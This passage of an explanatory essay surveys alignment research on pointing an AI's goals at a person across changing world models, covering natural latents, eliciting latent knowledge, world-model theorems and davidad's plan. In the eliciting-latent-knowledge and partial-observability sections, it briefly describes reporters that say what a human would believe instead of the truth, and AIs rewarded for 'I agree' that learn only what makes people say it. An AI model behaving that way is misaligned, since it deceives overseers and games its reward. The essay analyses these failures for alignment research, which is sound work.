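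Leake's dialogue instead predicts that the first AI's single action will almost certainly be to build and launch a better AI, which people would find much harder to check than a page of advice. Another comment argued that the dialogue's plan puts so many constraints on the AI that it would probably have to be strongly superintelligent to work at all. Orthogonal itself wants a goal that is aligned "starting from a certain point", and says that designers must make sure the system is past that point when they launch it. This is nearly the opposite of degrading gracefully, and designers could not use logical induction to find the point.

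### What the AI's physics has to get right

An AI needs physics to estimate what its actions would do, because the person's verdict depends on that. The physics doesn't have to be true at the lowest level. If every estimate Û(*a*) is within ε of the true score U(*a*), and *a*\* is the best action available, then the AI's choice *a* satisfies

$$U(a)\ge \hat U(a)-\varepsilon\ge \hat U(a^*)-\varepsilon\ge U(a^*)-2\varepsilon$$

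If all errors, including those in physics, together shift each score by at most 0.01, the chosen action is at most 0.02 worse than the best. In the vaccine example, a mistake about quarks would not noticeably change any score, but a mistake about the immune system could change the choice.

However, the bound must hold for every action the AI considers, and a physics that works for ordinary actions may not guarantee that. An AI that searches for the best action can end up choosing the one its physics is most wrong about. For example, classical physics is accurate enough for building bridges, but an AI that believed it and searched through millions of power plant designs might choose a machine for harvesting the unlimited energy that the theory wrongly predicts in the ultraviolet catastrophe.

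But the AI could build a small version of the machine first and see that it doesn't work. An AI can test its physical predictions this way, at least when the test is safe, so it can find and correct the errors in its physics that matter to its plans. It has no such test for its beliefs about what the person would conclude after a thousand years.

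## Can a learned world model take the place of physics?

An AI that learns by experiment will build a detailed world model that includes the people it deals with. Designers could therefore leave the physics to the AI, without writing down any laws of nature themselves. Once the AI had learned its model, they would find the part that represents the person and aim the goal at it. But they would have to identify that part correctly, and do so again whenever the AI retrains or goes through an ontological shift.

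The term "world model" has no single agreed meaning in machine learning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that include models of how an environment changes, video generators and learned simulators. It also notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. A world model could therefore leave out fundamental physics, but it may also leave out a person's values.

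### Models that designers can read

One of Arbital's proposals for the diamond maximizer is a "transparent prior", which allows only hypotheses in a format that the programmers understand. AIXI-atomic's format was also readable, but it allowed only one kind of physics, while a transparent prior would include an explanation for every computable series of observations. Arbital's simplest example, which it calls unrealistic, is a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of variables at successive moments with arrows from causes to effects. With a network like this, unlike with one of AIXI's programs, the programmers could define the goal by tracing the arrows back from the pixels to the light, and from the light to the object that reflected it.

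The goal then needs to describe the object rather than give its location in the model. Suppose the AI has learned diamonds as a useful category on its own and stored the category as number 803,844. A search for "things bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron" would find it whatever its number, and could run again after every update. Arbital suggests that a similar search may find the AI's programmers as the agents that caused its code. A value pointer could describe its person as the agent that produced certain records.

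The search can still fail, because the simplest network might simulate some other program that simulates the world. The diamonds would then be as hard to find as in AIXI's hypotheses. The search could also return several matches, in which case Arbital recommends asking the programmers which one they meant rather than pursuing a mixture of them, especially if the matches would lead to different plans.

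Arbital's other proposal is a multi-level map, in which the AI knows that a person consists of atoms but doesn't list the atoms. When Arbital's article appeared, nobody had proposed a theory of probability for such maps, even for a computer with unlimited power. The article suggests starting with two levels. The AI should be able to fill in the lower level only where it needs to, and it should have a prior over many possible maps instead of a single handmade one. Causal abstraction, the test for coarse models of a person, instead compares two levels that someone has already supplied. With a good multi-level map, a discovery about quarks would change the bottom level without changing the concept of "person".

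Arbital also suggests that designers may be able to avoid much of the problem in practice if they can read changes to the AI's representation as fast as they happen, or if routine changes leave some levels intact. That is a reason to prefer many small updates over retraining from scratch, which may leave no level intact.

### Values that refer to the person's own model

Even if designers can read a learned model, they still need to know what to look for in it. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) begins with the observation that people mostly value things they infer rather than things they sense. Statisticians call these latent variables. For example, we can infer someone's happiness from their smile. People also care about the true state of these variables, not just their own estimates. Someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago wants the friend to be alive and happy, even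 if they will never hear any news.

These variables belong to the person's model of the world, and the AI's model may have nothing that corresponds to them. Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy. Convincing this person that the ghosts are happy would not fulfill the wish, but there are no ghosts to help. The AI may predict the world badly if it uses the person's model, but the things the person values may be undefined if it uses its own model. The pointers problem is to say which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the ones in the person's model, and what "correspond" means.

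Asking the person to rank outcomes doesn't solve this problem. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds. One world has a genocide in a distant country, but none of the pictures show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. The pictures from another world include news photographs of mass graves, and the person ranks it low. The AI may conclude that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news. Watching what people do reveals even less about some of their values, since they may care about strangers whom none of their choices affect.

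One commenter argued against a general rule for matching variables because it would impose an answer from outside. People have experience of valuing things that turned out not to exist, and the commenter thought the AI should learn which ways of dealing with this they endorse. A value pointer that refers to the conclusions someone would reach after long reflection already leaves this problem to that person, who can study the AI's physics and decide what the original concern was really about. The designers then have far less to match between the models, but they still have to match the person, who is a latent variable in their own model of the world.

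Another reader sketched a way to define a goal for every hypothesis in advance. The designers begin with a loose model that contains the variables they care about but leaves most of the laws open. Each hypothesis *h* that the AI considers has to come with a map ι (iota) from its own states *s* to the states of the loose model, and the map has to respect whatever the loose model does specify about change. The reward is then

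$$r_h(s)=r(\iota_h(s))$$

No discovery can leave this reward undefined, because every hypothesis in the class includes a map. AIXI-atomic's classical atoms would be far too strict a starting model, but a model containing little besides people and what they say would fit almost any physics. However, two hypotheses could make the same predictions and still differ on which physical states count as "the person agrees". The sketch leaves open what an AI could learn in that case.

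### Asking the model

Designers who can't read a model might train another program to answer questions about it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe this idea in their report on eliciting latent knowledge, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One program, the predictor, takes a plan for operating the vault's machinery and predicts what the cameras will show. A second, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The designers train the reporter on cases where people know the answer.

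A reporter that translates what the predictor has worked out about the diamond would do as well in this training as one that works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two disagree only when the video would mislead people, for example because a thief has put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, and the training data contain no such cases. Choosing the simpler reporter may not help, because an honest translation from a large and unfamiliar model could be very long. A value pointer has the same problem if it relies on the reporter's answer about what someone would conclude after a thousand years. The reporter might describe the actual conclusion or what the designers would expect it to be.

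Finding the honest translation requires matching the predictor's ontology to ours. One response to the report argues that no automatic method could do this from a limited set of examples, because such a method would prove far too much. In this argument, the method must produce a reporter that never answers yes when the truth is no, although it may answer no when the truth is yes. The reporter must also answer yes correctly in at least one case that people couldn't have judged for themselves.

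These requirements look modest, but designers could apply the method repeatedly. Suppose there are 1,000 possible cases, the diamond is safe in 400 of them, and people can confirm 50 of the 400. The first reporter adds at least one case to the 50. Its yes answers are always right, so the designers can add them to the examples, train a new predictor and find another reporter. After at most 350 rounds, the reporters together answer yes in all 400 cases and in no others. (The argument assumes that designers can always find a suitable new predictor, and it doesn't show that the process would finish if there were infinitely many cases.)

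Its proponents doubt this because the answers in unfamiliar cases often depend on what people value. They imagine a surgical robot that turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog looks healthy, but it starves because its body can no longer use any food on Earth. A diamond mirrored the same way would be as good as before. The change therefore matters for "Is the dog healthy?" but not for "Is the diamond in the vault?" The reporter could make that distinction only if it had learned what people want from dogs and diamonds, and the examples contained only factual answers.

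Several commenters objected. One pointed out that the argument starts with questions that have clear answers in every case, but its surprising conclusion depends on cases where the question itself is unclear. Another suggested letting the reporter answer "ambiguous". An AI protecting the diamond could then choose plans that led to a clear yes, without having to settle what happens to a diamond that someone has taken apart and rebuilt. A third thought the process could stop at a limited set of cases that are safe to judge, such as those that follow logically from the examples. The proponents replied that knowing where to stop also requires knowing what people value. They agreed that they had no formal proof of impossibility.

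The argument also depends heavily on the reporter never being wrong. If each round has a 0.1% chance of adding a false yes, the chance of getting through 350 rounds without one is about 70%, and at 1% it is about 3%. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a method that is merely very reliable, because such a method wouldn't lead to a perfect reporter. Its proponents suspect that a considerably weaker guarantee would lead to the same result.

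The option to answer "ambiguous" is useful for locating a person, because an AI can keep to situations where it is clear who the person is. It is less useful for long reflection, because someone who has reflected for a thousand years may have changed so much that people would disagree about whether they are still the same person.

### Variables that different models share

Models of the same world might share some variables even if they otherwise differ. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when they must. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with entirely different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure her latent variable Λ (lambda) can be worked out from Bob's, whatever his is.

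Her variable has to meet two conditions. The first, mediation, requires it to explain everything that *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common, so that once its value is known, neither gives any information about the other:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

The second, redundancy, requires each observable to reveal the variable without help from the other. *H* measures the uncertainty that remains, in bits:

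$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\le\varepsilon_{\text{red}} \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\le\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas. Any fair-sized portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and two portions that are far apart have nothing else in common. Their theorem is that if Bob's variable satisfies mediation to within an error of ε_med, then

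$$H(\Lambda_{\text{Alice}}\mid\Lambda_{\text{Bob}})\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

For example, suppose a writer sends two letters in the same language, which is equally likely to be French or English. Each letter also has a random digit at the top. Alice's variable is the language. She can identify it from either letter, and it is all that the letters have in common, so both errors are zero. Bob has no concept of a language. His variable has 20 values, one for each combination of words and digit that the first letter could have. It also explains why the letters match, and Alice can recover the language by sorting his 20 values into two groups of ten. She could recover it from any variable that explains the match, because such a variable must determine the language. Bob can't recover his variable from Alice's, because the digit doesn't depend on the language.

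In practice the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell work out the case of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The bias explains everything the two batches have in common, so ε_med is zero. One batch nearly always reveals which side won in the other, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the winning side to within about 0.12 bits, which is like being a little over 98% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question. Almost all the uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. Similarly, a person's firm opinions may carry over from one model to another, while finely balanced ones may not.

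If a new theory of physics replaces one that correctly predicted two parts of the world, and the new theory explains everything those parts have in common, then any natural latent of the old theory is still there in the new one. Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that models often converge. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they didn't already have most of the right categories, and researchers have merged separately trained neural networks.

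Whether a person is a natural latent depends on what the designers want to find. A person's identity comes close, because a photograph, a voice recording or a page of handwriting can each be enough to reveal who the person is. Mediation holds less well, because two letters from the same week may share a mood as well as a writer. Letters written years apart have less in common besides their writer, so they are a better choice of observables.

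A hidden trait is much harder to preserve in the next model. Wentworth and Lorell prove that redundancy is necessary as well as sufficient, because Bob can always use *X*₁ itself as his variable. If the first batch of records doesn't reveal that someone would become bitter after years alone, Bob can leave the bitterness out of his model and still explain everything the records have in common. No record reveals the person's verdict after a thousand years either, so nothing guarantees that the next model will include it.

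The theorem also requires the two agents to agree on how to divide the world into *X*₁ and *X*₂, and on what to predict for them. If an AI predicts someone much better than the designers can, its predictions may match theirs only for simple observations. Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. Even where a translation exists, the theorem doesn't supply it, so someone still has to find out which of Bob's variables to use.

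### What trained models have learned

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that predicts planets' positions well has also learned Newton's laws. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which is easy to calculate from the law of gravitation, but its force predictions for our own solar system were poor.

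To see what law the network was using, Vafa and colleagues ran a computer search for the formula that best matched its force predictions. They ran it on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In three of the five, the force didn't depend on distance. When they applied the same search to a model given the true masses, velocities and positions, it found the correct law every time. The network seems to have learned a collection of rules of thumb rather than one law.

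A second experiment used the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves suggested legal moves about 90% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the networks treated two games alike when they led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70, but an untrained one scored 0.71. When the researchers trained another network to draw the board, it often drew the wrong one, but with the same legal moves as the right one, so it had kept the information it needed to predict what could come next.

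A model that learns to predict someone's next words may likewise fail to distinguish states of mind that lead to the same words. For example, a person who agrees with a plan and one who has given up arguing against it may write the same reply, but a value pointer needs to tell them apart. The experiments show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee such distinctions, but they used small networks, each trained on a single kind of data. Large models trained on much more data may well make the distinction.

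*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure with the planets to choices in the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins without giving the network any information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers ordinary numerical coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. To find out what it was calculating, they looked for weighted sums of its internal values that matched known physical quantities. The table gives the R² of the best match.

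| | Sees 2 past positions | Sees 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the planet | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | About 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Long-range predictions | Less accurate | More accurate |

With a memory of two positions, the network calculates forces, as Newton did. With a memory of 100, it fits an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Kepler did, and predicts better because noise affects it less. The planets obeyed the same laws in both cases, so the designers' choice of memory length determined the network's ontology.

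Suppose a designer had pointed a goal at "force" in the first network and then retrained the network with a longer memory to improve its predictions. The old pointer would now match force poorly. The network would still contain the information, since force can be calculated from the planet's position, but the designer would have to find a new way to read it. That is easy here because physicists know the formula for force and can check whether they have found it. Nobody has a formula for what a particular person would conclude after a thousand years, and Liu and colleagues note that their method requires knowing in advance what to look for.

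The two networks should also respond differently to a change that neither has seen. If an asteroid knocked a planet into a new orbit, a network that works out forces would need only two positions after the collision to predict the new orbit. A network that fits one ellipse to 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one for some time. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model of the mechanism generalizes to situations very unlike its training. A value pointer also needs to generalize this way, so the model with the best predictions could be the wrong one to choose.

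### What a capable agent has to know

These results concern networks that only predict. For agents that act, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that some knowledge of the world is unavoidable. Their agent lives in a world with a finite number of states, and it can follow instructions with up to *n* steps. On every such instruction, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can give it instructions and watch its choices can then estimate the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

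$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to offer the agent a choice of bets. Suppose an action opens a door with some unknown probability. Before trying the action 100 times, the agent must choose between two goals, "the door opens at most *k* times" and "the door opens more than *k* times". A good agent picks the more likely goal. If it switches from the second goal to the first when *k* reaches 30, the probability is about 30%.

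With δ = 0.1, the error for a probability of one half is at most 0.075 when *n* = 101 and at most 0.0075 when *n* = 10,001. For a probability of 0.001 and *n* = 101, the limit on the error is 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself, so a capable agent may know very little about rare events. Agents that only care about the immediate result of their next action don't need a world model. Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agent failed completely at some instructions, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but they still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

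This is consistent with the experiment on planets. Richens and colleagues count any accurate prediction of the next state as a world model, and Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted the next position extremely well, though it lacked a variable for force. The theorem doesn't show which variables an agent uses to make its predictions, so designers can't use it to find where the agent represents a person.

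The method also requires someone to name the states before questioning the agent, which is easy for doors. But to find out how likely an argument is to change someone's mind, designers would have to give the agent goals that mention the state "this person has changed their mind". Getting the agent to understand that state as they do is the pointers problem again. If designers can solve it, retraining is less of a threat, because they can put the same questions to any sufficiently capable agent, whatever its internal design.

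Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can see the whole state of the world, but a person's state of mind is hidden. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this assumption and also allows agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. The result applies even to an agent that can't tell any two states apart, because the goals still refer to the true states. To choose the more likely of two such goals, the agent has to know the true probabilities, even if it will never find out whether it succeeded.

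Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer only to observations. In the extreme case, where every state looks the same, an agent can achieve such goals perfectly while knowing nothing about the underlying world. This matters for training, because designers can reward an AI only for results they can observe. If they reward it when someone says "I agree", it has to learn what makes people say it, but it may never need to represent whether they mean it.

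### Plans that keep several models

Designers could also avoid relying on any single learned model. David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, has proposed that people and language models write an explicit model of the world together and check it line by line. Kolly and Segerie explain in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* that the result would be a collection of models, since scientists often have competing theories. Before an AI carried out a plan, a computer would have to verify that the plan was acceptable under every model in the collection. Suppose the limit on the risk of injury is 1%, and two models put the risk at 0.1% and 1.5%. The average is 0.8%, but the AI would not be allowed to go ahead because the second estimate exceeds the limit.

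The plan doesn't require fundamental physics. Kolly and Segerie say the models need to cover only quantum chemistry and larger scales, because an AI that has passed such strict checks would be unlikely to run risky physics experiments. Scientists would still have to formalize a large part of human knowledge. The models would use infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind PreDCA. Kolly and Segerie report Kosoy's estimate that only three people fully understood its founding texts.

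People would write their requirements in the language of the models, so they would have to revise the requirements whenever the models gained new concepts. Kolly and Segerie compare this to programmers adapting their changes to a new version of shared code. People would be rebinding the goals by hand and checking each step. But the requirements mostly limit harm. In one example from Dalrymple, keeping sound below 80 decibels protects people's hearing without any understanding of music. Most of the plan's goals come from negotiation between many groups, and none depends on what one person would conclude after reflection.

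Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI also keeps several theories of the world and assigns probabilities to them, but it answers questions instead of acting. Richens and colleagues class it with passive oracles, which are essentially world models. Designers could ask it what a particular person would conclude after a thousand years, and it could average the answers from its theories. But nothing in it singles out a person, so each theory would need its own way to identify that person. If the theories had different ontologies, the designers would also have to make sure that all the answers were about the same person.
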